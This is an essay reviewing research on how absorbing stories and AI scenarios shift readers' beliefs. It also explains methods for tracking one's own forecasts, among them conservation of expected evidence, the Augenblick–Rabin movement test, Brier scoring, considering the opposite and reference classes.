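In three experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. Those who were more absorbed in the story gave higher estimates of how often stabbings happen. In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed readers averaged 11.35 on an index that combined two eight-step questions, and the less absorbed averaged 10.26, a difference of only about one step across the two questions.

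In the second experiment, Green and Brock asked 69 students to go back through the story and circle anything that seemed false. The less absorbed readers made 10.5 circles on average, and the more absorbed made about 4. Students who scored high on a standard questionnaire about enjoying hard thinking made about as many circles as everyone else.

All these results are correlations, so perhaps people who already thought the world was violent found the story more absorbing. Green and Brock tested this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks before the reading, and found that those beliefs didn't predict absorption. That makes this explanation less likely, but the same people might still be both easily absorbed and easily alarmed. To settle this, the researchers needed to change how absorbed people were, and their first attempts failed. They told some students to immerse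 themselves in the role of the victim's sister and others to look for difficult words, but the instructions made no reliable difference to absorption. Some of the students looking for words said they had got caught up in the story anyway.

The fourth experiment succeeded with a milder story, about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on an iceberg and refuse to eat each other. Some students read it normally, while others looked for words too hard for a fourth-grader. On a 7-point scale of agreement with beliefs that the story implied, students who read normally averaged 4.86, those who looked for hard words averaged 4.65, and those who hadn't read the story averaged 4.50.

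So absorption probably did change beliefs slightly, but these were beliefs about things like whether people should lay down their lives for their best friends. The evidence that absorption raises estimates of how often bad things happen is still correlational. It's reasonable to expect an absorbed reader of an AI scenario to raise fewer objections, but these experiments don't prove that this will raise the reader's probability estimates.

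Labelling the story as a newspaper report, fiction or a physician's dream made little difference to what students believed after reading it. Many students in the first three experiments misremembered the label, which could have explained this. But in the fourth, Green and Brock made everyone confirm the label before reading, and it still had no effect. A note saying that an AI scenario is only a scenario may therefore have little effect on what readers believe.

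More recent work suggests that absorbed readers are somewhat more reflective. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024), a review of the field, describes absorption as rising and falling during a story, with attention strongest at the suspenseful points. In one study, the more absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. Readers whose own experience contradicts a story may become critical and lose their absorption. A programmer may therefore be more critical of the pages of *AI 2027* about automated programming, and less absorbed in them, than the pages about diplomacy.

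### Beliefs two weeks later

A story's influence can grow after people finish reading it. In a 2007 experiment by Markus Appel and Tobias Richter, some participants read a fictional story whose characters made claims about the real world, and others read an unrelated story. The claims influenced readers' beliefs immediately, and more strongly two weeks later. People's certainty about these beliefs dipped right after reading but was back to normal after two weeks.

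One explanation is that people remember a claim longer than its source. Right after reading, they know it came from a made-up story and discount it a little. Two weeks later, it may just feel like something they know. Green and Appel describe another possible cause, which is that people keep thinking about a story after it ends, for example by imagining a different ending. *Transportation and need for affect in narrative persuasion* (Appel and Richter, 2010) discusses the idea that absorption in a story makes people's beliefs more susceptible to its content.

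A single experiment with one story can't show that the effects of fiction usually grow over time. But it means that someone who compares her estimates just before and just after reading a scenario may miss part of the change.

### Concern and felt closeness

Experiments on AI have measured several reactions that are easy to confuse. *Concern* is how much a risk worries someone, *felt closeness* is how near it seems to their own life, and *stated probability* is how likely they say it is. A person who reads a well-told account of a car crash may drive home more nervously without changing her estimate of how many crashes happen each year.

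One study measured how reading about AI harms affected the concern of 1,794 participants from the US, the UK and Australia. Each read a short story about a harm such as biased facial recognition, a deepfake, a harmful chatbot or a chemical weapon designed with AI. Every story came in two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. Concern rose after both versions, but more after the stories about victims. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, and the researchers attributed the extra concern to this vividness on the basis of a statistical analysis.

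The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, and the others came from news reports, so being invented doesn't seem to have weakened it. But the study measured concern, not perceived probability, and a story about a victim can make a harm seem more terrible without making it seem more likely.

In *The As-If Machine* (October 2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues report two experiments on felt closeness. Their system asks people about their lives, invents the beginning of a story in which some event affects them, and suggests continuations as they write the rest. In one experiment, participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding; in the other, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared them with people who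 read a ready-made story on the same topic, and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite security (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with a ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
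| Policy attitudes, compared with a ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to above about 64% of it. Closeness rose by almost the same amount in both experiments, but support for the relevant policies rose much more in the one on satellite security. Part of that difference may be because the first experiment measured attitudes with only two questions and the second with seven. Attitudes about science funding hardly changed except among people who knew little about the topic.

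Both experiments used stories written with the help of AI, but neither was about the risks of AI. Policy attitudes also aren't probability judgements, since someone can want better protection for satellites and still think an attack is unlikely.

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) did ask about likelihood in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, an experiment on climate change. They gave American parents two descriptions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't. Some parents read about both futures in a dry report. Others read the same content in AI-written letters from a person living in 2050, who in one group was supposedly their own child. The letters made parents feel more empathy for people in 2050, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to a charity.

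The letters also made the *good* future seem less likely, by 0.42 points on a 7-point scale when they came from a stranger and by 0.30 when they came from the parent's child. They hardly changed how likely the bad future seemed. These results don't fit the idea that making a future vivid simply makes it seem more probable. Perhaps the letters made the contrast between the two futures so stark that the good one seemed hard to reach.

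Powdthavee and colleagues didn't plan this last analysis in advance, so it is tentative. The groups may also have differed from the start. The researchers kept only the 1,654 parents who had opened both futures, which left 659 in the report group but 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If patient parents were more likely to get through both letters, the letter groups ended up with a higher proportion of them.

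### Stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity with little power, read one of eleven arguments about AI, rated how compelling it was, and then gave their estimate again.

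In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it the same. The arguments for AI risk raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the overall average estimate of 24%.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, introduced as a reason AI might threaten humanity but saying only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It had the third-highest score for being compelling, although it was among the three worst at raising people's estimates. Overall, it performed much like the real arguments. So when people in this poll called an argument compelling, that didn't show it had given them a reason to think catastrophe more likely. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

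Counterarguments had a larger effect. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and describe the project as small and scrappy. They also found that answers depended on whether people typed a number, used a slider or chose from ranges. But the reversal fits the jury experiment described earlier, in which people who had read one side's case often forgot the other side until someone asked.

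People who lowered their estimates weren't always making a mistake. The argument from expert opinion did worst. It mentioned that experts put substantial credence, such as 5%, on human extinction, and a commenter suggested that people lowered their own estimates because of this number. It is sensible for someone who starts at 24% to lower her estimate after learning that experts are nearer 5%.

Larger changes followed a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then had a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers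 of the 89 who completed surveys both before and after.

The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad went from 50% to 70%. That sounds like a shift of 20 points, but people had chosen from seven ranges, and the median had only moved from one range to the next. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 respondents, 61% didn't change their answer at all. Those who knew the least about the subject changed the most:

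| Earlier knowledge of the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One person had never heard of the topic. Newcomers may have changed their minds because they were hearing good arguments for the first time or because they didn't know the objections, and the data fit both explanations. The experts' downward shift comes from just two people.

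Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Kestin and Soares calculate that this result is 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move upwards as it is if upward and downward changes were equally likely, which is good evidence that the shift wasn't random. But the survey had no control group, so it can't show what caused the shift. The arguments may have persuaded people, but some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and others may have changed their answers just from thinking about the subject for an hour. The respondents had also chosen to attend, and their median before the event was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in a 2023 survey.

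People answering the question were also told to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so their answers were conditional probabilities. Someone who answered 70% but expected strict regulation could give a much lower overall probability without contradicting themselves.

The closest thing to a randomised test of an AI scenario is a pilot study of 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half first read a scenario in which China's AI begins to improve itself rapidly, and decided, as US president, whether to order a military strike. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China within 100 years. The people who had read the scenario gave higher probabilities for all four. They gave mutual inspections of AI labs a 28% chance, compared with 23% in the other group.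 With so few people, the differences could easily be noise, although a combined test was only just statistically significant. The vivid story about conflict may have made cooperation seem more likely, perhaps by making the need for it more obvious.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared the forecasts of people randomly assigned to read a long AI scenario with those of people who weren't. The studies above used single arguments, short stories and letters, a few minutes of writing and an hour-long event. So nobody knows how much *AI 2027* changes its readers' probability estimates, or whether it makes them more accurate.

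A good experiment would have one group read the scenario, another read a dry summary of the same claims and reasons, and a third read something unrelated. All three would forecast the same events immediately afterwards and again two weeks later, and some of the events would be close enough to check. If the scenario and the summary had the same effect, the arguments would probably be responsible. If the scenario changed people's forecasts more, its vividness or plot would be contributing too, and the outcomes could show whether that made the forecasts more accurate.

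### In defence of vivid scenarios

An AI scenario can give readers a good deal of new information, whereas Carroll's students got none from imagining a Carter victory. Writing a plan out in detail can reveal how one event would lead to another, or show that two parts of the plan contradict each other. A reader who changes her mind because of such a discovery has a good reason to.

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* makes this case for policy proposals. It challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes things better. The group thinks that many proposals would fall apart, and gives some simplified examples:

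- *Retraining workers* has helped with earlier kinds of automation. But once AI can do all office work, the writer has to say which jobs people would retrain for, and how long it would be before AI could do those too.
- *Beating China to AGI* sounds like a strategy until the writer has to say what the United States would do with a one-year lead. The essay borrows this question from the blogger Gwern.
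- *Making AI companies liable for harm* might prevent some risky products. But in the world of *AI 2027*, the leading company has to decide whether to keep using an AI it may not control while a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the threat of lawsuits does little to settle that.

While writing the scenario that became *Plan A*, the group wanted the US and China to agree on a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers. It then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology to verify compliance, and that much of this technology didn't exist. The group went back and added a crash programme to the scenario to develop the technology, and also changed its real policy priorities.

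Suppose a reader had given a robust agreement of this kind a 20% chance by 2035 without thinking about verification. She now realises that the agreement needs verification technology, which she thinks has a 60% chance of being ready in time. If she had been assuming that the technology would be ready, she should lower her estimate to 20% × 60% = 12%. She could explain that 8-point drop to someone who had never read the scenario. But if she finishes a gripping chapter about the agreement's collapse and puts the chance at 5%, she still needs a reason for the other 7 points.

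Vividness can also correct an estimate that was too low. People find it hard to give enough probability to something they can't picture, as the fault-tree experiment showed with cars, and a detailed story may persuade them to take it seriously. Kestin and Soares point out that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. We can't know whether a vivid scenario would have improved those sober forecasts, but they show that someone who avoids vivid stories can still badly underestimate AI.

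The AI Futures Project acknowledges several dangers in its method. A scenario follows a single path, and attaching probabilities to its events (the government nationalises AGI "with 38% probability") would be awkward, so readers can't tell which parts the writers are sure of. Writers can become more confident while staying confused about something they glossed over. They may also overestimate the chance of their own story because they have imagined it in detail. For these reasons the group recommends outside reviewers, several different scenarios, and policies that would work in many of them. It also says that writing a good scenario for a policy isn't enough to show that the policy is good.

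One of the essay's tests is whether everyone in the story acts in their own interests. A commenter objected that real leaders often don't, and that a public insult could change American policy even if the country's interests stayed the same. The essay allows for irrational actors if the writer explains why they behave that way, but a scenario in which everyone follows their incentives could still be tidier than the real world.

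The group's best example also shows that writing a scenario can teach more than reading one. The writers discovered the verification problem because their draft didn't work without a solution. In the published version, the technology arrives on time, and readers may never notice how much depends on it.

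## Recording and testing one's own changes of belief

Nobody has measured how reading a long AI scenario changes people's forecasts, but readers can test the effect on themselves by writing down their probabilities before and after reading. A written record is more reliable than memory. *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, a psychology blog post, describes an experiment in which a discussion changed participants' opinions on an issue, sometimes completely. They misremembered their earlier opinions and said the discussion had only reinforced what they already thought. The control group recalled their earlier opinions correctly.

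### A record with four questions

1. Before reading, write a few questions, each with a deadline and a clear way to settle the answer. "Will AI cause trouble between America and China?" is too vague. Some questions should have deadlines within a year or so, and at least one should be a control, meaning that the scenario has no bearing on it.
2. Write a probability for each question.
3. Read the scenario, write the probabilities again, and name the fact or argument behind each change.
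4. Write a page describing a rival course of events, as explained below, and estimate again.
5. About six weeks later, estimate once more without looking back at the earlier answers, in case the story's influence has grown.

Here is an invented record by someone who read *AI 2040: Plan A* in December 2026.

| Question | Before | After reading | After the rival page | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
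| Will the US and China sign an agreement by the end of 2030 that limits AI development and allows inspections? | 10% | 25% | 14% | 12% |
| Will Congress pass a law by the end of 2027 requiring outside audits of the largest AI developers? | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Will the US and China publish a joint text on inspecting AI data centres by the end of 2027? | 5% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| *Control:* will there be an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more anywhere in 2027? | 60% | 60% | 65% | 60% |

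The reader could name one argument for the 15-point rise in the first row that was new to her, which was that a country losing the race might welcome an enforced tie. She thought it was worth about 4 points and couldn't account for the other 11. Her reason for the change in the second row was that the scenario had reminded her that AI could become a big issue in a presidential campaign. But the next presidential election is in November 2028, after her deadline, so this reason hardly supported the change.

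The control once rose by 5 points, although she had learned nothing about earthquakes. Her numbers evidently vary by about that much, so she shouldn't treat the 3-point change in the third row as meaningful. If the control had jumped right after she finished the scenario, she might have suspected that the scenario's mood was affecting all her answers, though she would need more than one control to be confident.

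### Conservation of expected evidence

A reader can check one thing before opening the scenario. For any claim C and any piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(C) = P(E) × P(C given E) + P(not E) × P(C given not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the beliefs she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each, and it must equal her current belief. This rule is often called conservation of expected evidence, and mathematicians call it the martingale property.

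Suppose she gives the US–China agreement a 10% chance, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the scenario will contain a convincing account of why China would sign. If finding such an account would raise her estimate to 24%, then not finding one must lower it to 4%, because 30% × 24% + 70% × 4% = 10%. Many people would plan to go up to 24% if the account convinces them and stay at 10% if it doesn't. That plan breaks the rule because its average is 14.2%. A missing account is evidence against the deal, just as the risk officer's silence was evidence against a banking crisis.

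Now suppose she expects her estimate to be around 20% after reading the scenario. If this is because she already knows something she hasn't taken into account, such as the main argument, which a friend has told her, she should raise her estimate now. Otherwise she expects something other than evidence to sway her, such as the quality of the writing, and should plan to discount that part of the change.

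The rule applies to the average, so she can still predict which direction is more likely. An 80% chance of rising to 12% and a 20% chance of falling to 2% also average 10%. Her estimate will probably rise slightly, but the smaller chance of a larger fall balances this.

Readers usually know what kind of text they are about to open. Suppose a reader's estimate of the probability of catastrophe rises after every dark scenario and falls by the same amount after every reassuring essay. Her average change may be zero, but she could have predicted each change from the title. To detect this pattern, she should average her changes separately for each kind of text.

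### The movement test

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this rule into a test that doesn't require knowing what the right beliefs were. They define a belief's *movement* as the sum of its squared changes, and its *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), where p is the probability assigned. Uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational reasoner, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so on average people should change their minds only as much as they learn.

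In their simplest example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin to see whether both land heads. She starts by putting the probability at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

- If the first toss is heads, she goes to 50%, and then to 100% or 0%. Either way, her movement is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125.
- If the first toss is tails, she goes to 0% and stays there. Her movement is 0.25² = 0.0625.

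The two cases are equally likely, and their average is 0.1875, exactly the uncertainty she started with.

The proof takes one line of algebra. When a belief changes from p to q, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

By conservation of expected evidence, the average of q is p, so the average of the right-hand side is zero.

The estimates in the first row of the record are 10%, 25%, 14% and 12%. The movement is 0.15² + 0.11² + 0.02² = 0.035. Over these three revisions, uncertainty rose by 0.0156, from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.1056, so the reader finished slightly less certain than she began.

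That alone doesn't prove that she updated irrationally, because a rational person can meet good evidence for a claim and then good evidence against it. If there is no agreement by the end of 2030, her last change will be from 12% to 0%, and her total movement will be about 0.05, which is less than the 0.09 expected for a question that starts at 10%. If there is an agreement, the total will be about 0.81. Augenblick and Rabin's formula implies that we could reject rational updating at the usual 5% level only if the movement on a single settled question starting at 10% were above 1.64, which would take about three swings between 10% and 90%.

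Pooling many questions makes a habit of overreacting easier to detect, because its effects add up while luck tends to cancel out. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. The four questions above total about 0.06 so far. Settled questions contribute more because the last jump to 0% or 100% also counts. To reach 3, the reader would need about 33 settled questions that started at 10%, or 12 that started at 50%.

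Even then she could easily miss a moderate bias. In one set of simulations, Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who gave each piece of evidence 20% too much weight. The test detected the bias 10% of the time with 10 questions, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. As with related scenarios, forty questions count for little more than one if a single argument changes her answers to all of them.

The test can miss a scenario's influence on a reader because it detects a tendency to drift back towards 50%. A change that starts at 50% adds nothing to the result, whatever its size. If a gripping story raised a reader's estimate of catastrophe from 60% to 90%, the reader would even appear to have moved too little. The average change, with rises counted as positive and falls as negative, is a better check for a steady push in one direction.

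### How much forecasters move

In a 2019 working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Random reporting errors could produce some excess movement, but they would explain this much only if a person who believed 50% typically reported a number about 13 points away.

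The tendency also persisted. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among those who made more estimates than average. A reader who finds a lot of excess movement in a long record has therefore probably learned something about herself, and can expect to do it again. (The forecasters earned money for taking part but not for accuracy, which may have made some of them careless.)

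Prices on a large betting exchange came much closer to the ideal. They moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% too much after Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades. At the other extreme, Brown and Chan found in *How Much Can I Make?* (2025) that Americans' expectations about their own wages moved more than five times as much as the reduction in uncertainty justified.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A scenario's plot is usually weak evidence, so a big change in belief after reading one deserves suspicion. But a reader who trains herself never to react may also dismiss a result that ought to change her mind, such as AI solving a problem she thought was decades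 out of reach. Estimates are worth recording before and after major news, as well as after stories.

### Considering the opposite

Resolving to be fair is a weak remedy for a one-sided story. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 participants, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test an impression of someone's personality. Encouraging people to consider opposite possibilities, either by instructing them to or by making those possibilities more noticeable in the materials, reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Most people probably think they are already being fair, so asking for fairness doesn't give them anything new to do.

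Hirt and Markman tested whether the alternative has to be the exact opposite. In one experiment, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in a division of the 1993 season. Some then explained how Montreal might have come first, and some of those also explained how another team might have won. All the fans estimated Montreal's chances.

| What people explained | Average chance they gave Montreal |
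|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| A win by Montreal | 68.6% |
| Montreal, then St. Louis | 45.3% |
| Montreal, then Chicago | 51.4% |
| Montreal, then a team they chose themselves | 45.1% |
| Montreal, then Florida | 64.5% |

Explaining one outcome added about 23 points, and explaining a plausible rival removed most or all of that increase. Explaining a win by Florida hardly reduced it, because Florida was a new team that nobody expected to win. A reader who answers a scenario with an alternative she finds implausible may therefore stay as convinced as before.

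A rival scenario can help even if it ends the same way. In another experiment, with 548 students and two invented football teams, explaining both a narrow win and a convincing win by the *same* team also removed the bias. Hirt and Markman think a second explanation makes people realise the outcome is less predictable than it seemed, so they start to consider other possibilities.

However, the remedy returned people to the control group's answer, which isn't necessarily right. The control group gave Montreal 46% in a race between seven teams, although on average it ranked Philadelphia, the eventual winner, slightly higher. Someone whose estimate was poor before she read a scenario will still have a poor estimate after undoing the scenario's effect.

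Later studies have had mixed results. In a 2024 experiment, *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, considering the opposite lowered people's inflated estimates of how likely they were to use a supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%, but made no clear difference to some of their other ratings. It's also unclear how well people carry the habit over to new problems. In *‘Consider the Opposite’* (2020), van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues taught the technique and found no difference between their groups on new kinds of task, though one of their tests was unreliable. But Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that broader training, which included practice and personal feedback, improved people's decisions in a later business case. Until there is better evidence, readers should probably do the exercise each time instead of trusting that it has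 become a habit.

### Writing the rival page

For a scenario, the exercise is to write one page that starts from the same date and known facts but follows a different course. It should include dates and reasons, and the writer should find it believable. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, a 2023 study, used a similar exercise, asking people for at least three arguments for the opposite view and giving them an example. Three is a sensible target. Asking for a dozen could backfire, as it did when people had to recall twelve times they had been unassertive.

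The reader of *Plan A* might write that talks begin on schedule, but Chinese leaders refuse to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, for the reason Friedman suggested. An election then changes the American negotiating team, and by the end of 2030 the two countries have agreed only to keep talking. She records that writing this page lowered her estimate from 25% to 14%, which was her original 10% plus the 4 points she could justify.

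The rival page is also a story and can persuade more than it should, so she would have needed a separate reason to go below her original 10%. Someone who has just read a reassuring account should write a page in which things go badly.

### Scoring the near-term questions

When a question's deadline passes, the reader can score her answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If Congress passes no audit law by the end of 2027, her original 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04 and the 30% she gave after reading scores 0.09. If it does pass one, they score 0.64 and 0.49. An answer of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

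The score rewards honesty. If she believes the probability is q but writes p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the same uncertainty that appears in the movement test. It is the Brier score that honest forecasters expect to get if their probabilities are right.

A reader can check whether scenarios make her forecasts better or worse by comparing the average scores of forecasts she made before and after reading them, but this takes many questions. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 20% of the time, and that scenarios push her forecast from 20% to 30%. This makes her average score worse by only 0.01, while luck makes the difference on a single question vary by about 0.08. She would need roughly 250 settled questions to distinguish the harm from luck. If scenarios pushed her forecast to 50%,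 about 30 would be enough. She can therefore detect large errors within a few years, but she will rarely detect small ones.

Readers can't score most of the questions that draw them to AI scenarios in time to learn from the results. The question about a US–China agreement stays open until the end of 2030, and one about who controls the world in 2045 stays open much longer. A correct forecast of human extinction could never be scored, because no one would be left to do it. Doing well on near-term questions also doesn't guarantee good judgement on distant ones, and this applies to Kokotajlo's record too. For distant questions, readers mostly have to rely on the reasons they wrote down and on comparisons with outside figures.

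### Are the numbers too precise?

A written estimate of a 10% chance of a US–China agreement records what one person thought on one day. Nobody knows whether the chance is 10% or 14%, so anyone who quoted the 10% as a measurement would be misusing it. The objection that such numbers only make a guess look scientific is therefore right about the size of the probability.

But the record is meant to show changes in belief, which words like "unlikely" can hide. A reader who called the agreement "unlikely" both before and after reading could have gone from 10% to 25% without noticing. The numbers only have to be precise enough to reveal a change of that size.

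Recorded probabilities can be fairly rough. In one simulation, Augenblick and Rabin found that rounding to the nearest 5% altered the measured movement by about 0.1%, while rounding to the nearest 10% inflated it by about 9%. The error varied in size and direction between simulations but was usually small. Rounding to the nearest 5% is therefore fine for most questions. It doesn't work for very small probabilities, because 1% and 2% would both become zero even though one is twice the other. Those are clearer written as "1 in 100" or "1 in 50".

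The objection is strongest when a reader has no idea whether something has a 1% or a 30% chance. In that case, she can write down the whole range and check later whether either end has moved. If she goes from "1 to 30%" to "20 to 60%" after reading a good story, she should be able to say what she learned that ruled out the lower numbers.

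## Checking a scenario against base rates and expert panels

A reader who can only say a scenario's probability is "somewhere between 1 and 30%" can look for a figure independent of the scenario and her reaction to it. She might count what happened in comparable past cases, or look up what a panel of forecasters said about the same question. Both kinds of figure have sometimes been badly wrong about AI, so their track records matter too.

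### From a reference class to an estimate

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued for using base rates in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), partly with a story about a team Kahneman had belonged to in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. The members, including an expert on curricula, estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. A few minutes later, a colleague asked the expert how similar teams had done from the same stage. He said that about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of one that had finished in less than seven years. The team finished eight years later.

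Kahneman and Lovallo use *inside view* for a forecast built from the details of the case, and *outside view* for one built from the statistics of similar cases. The expert already knew the statistics but didn't think to use them until someone asked.

Suppose that in a scenario, the United States and China sign an AI treaty with inspections less than two years after their first formal talks. A reader can check this in three steps.

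1. *Choose the class before counting.* Otherwise it's tempting to pick the class that gives the answer one wanted. Nuclear arms talks between Washington and Moscow seem a fair choice, since they also involved rivals, a dangerous technology and the problem of catching cheats.
2. *Count, and include the failures.* SALT I took about two and a half years, SALT II six and a half, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles six, START I nine and New START one. So one treaty in five took less than two years. But a list of treaties leaves out talks that never produced one. The two blocs negotiated over troops in central Europe from 1973 to 1989 and then gave up. With those talks included, the base rate is one in six, or 17%.
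3. *Adjust for what is different this time, and write down why.* New START was quick partly because it could build on earlier inspections, and an AI treaty would have nothing similar to build on. If the reader thinks this halves the odds, they go from 1:5 to 1:10, which is 9%. If she also thinks a recent AI accident has frightened both governments enough to double the odds, she is back at 17%.

For a quantity, such as a length of time, Kahneman and Tversky had earlier suggested a formula:

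new estimate = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between such estimates and what happens. If the estimates don't predict outcomes at all, r is 0 and the class average is the best answer. The curriculum team estimated about 2 years, and teams that finished took about 8.5. With r at 0.2, which is a guess, the formula gives 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5) = 7.2 years. This figure assumes the team finishes, so the forecast also has to include the 40% chance that it gives up.

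### One claim, two reference classes

Choosing a class is harder for economic growth than for the treaty example, where one stood out. An example is the claim that within ten years of AI becoming able to do nearly all human work, the world economy will grow by more than 20% in a single year. World output grows by about 3% a year, and it hasn't grown by as much as 10% in any year since 1950.

One reasonable class is major new technologies: steam power, electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet. None of the five brought a year of growth anywhere near 20%. Zero out of five would give a probability of zero, which is far too confident for such a small sample. A common repair is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success after s successes in n cases as

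(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here it gives 1/7, or 14%.

The other class is changes in the basic way people make a living. The economist Robin Hanson describes history as a series of growth modes. In very round numbers, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with the first change and 67 times faster with the second. If AI brought another change like the second, the economy would double in under three months. Two successes out of two give 3/4, or 75%.

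So the answer is 14% or 75%, and people could defend either class.

Critics could also object to either reference class. We single out the farming and industrial revolutions because growth sped up, so every case in that class is bound to show faster growth. Both changes also took longer than ten years. The technologies in the other class all needed people to run them, while the AI in the claim would supply workers as well as tools. That might remove the main limit on growth, or energy shortages, slow construction and cautious regulators might limit it instead. People who disagree about explosive growth mostly disagree about this, so choosing a class means assuming an answer to the disputed question.

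Both classes also contain very few cases. Laplace's rule gives 50% with no cases at all, so the two revolutions only raised the answer from 50% to 75%. Adding one change that brought no such jump, such as the invention of writing, would reduce it to 60%. Averaging the results from the two classes gives about 45%, but hardly anyone who had thought about the question would defend that number. It's more useful to keep both answers and ask what evidence would show which class AI belongs to. If AI had taken over most office work in some country and that country's output was still growing by 3%, the first class would seem the better fit.

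### Kokotajlo's objection to the label

Kokotajlo (2021), who used to recommend the outside view, recommends in *Taboo “Outside View”* that people stop using the term. He noticed that they applied it to at least eight things, including counting similar cases, extending a trend, deferring to experts, and feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines was on both his list of things people called the outside view and his list of things they called the inside view. He roughly guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

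Kokotajlo objects that people trust other methods called "the outside view" because reference classes have a good reputation. Forecasting research gives some support to counting similar cases, but none to dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He opens with someone who argued that we *must* rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, because the method works best when there have been many takeoffs to count.

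He wants people to name the method they are using. He credits Yudkowsky with the distinction between an analogy, which can rest on a few loose similarities, and a reference class, which should have a larger sample and closer matches. By that standard, both sets of cases for economic growth are analogies with a formula applied to them, and "14%" and "75%" look more scientific than they are. The six arms talks are borderline.

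His criticism also applies to some of the corrections described earlier. Suppose a reader moves her estimate a few years later because she thinks writers favour short timelines. Kokotajlo points out that she has chosen the number of years by intuition and may not have considered biases in the other direction. He accepts this kind of adjustment as a technique, but not as a base rate. Dividing the number of catastrophe stories by an invented factor of eight is the same sort of correction, so it needed a range of factors and a check for overlooked biases.

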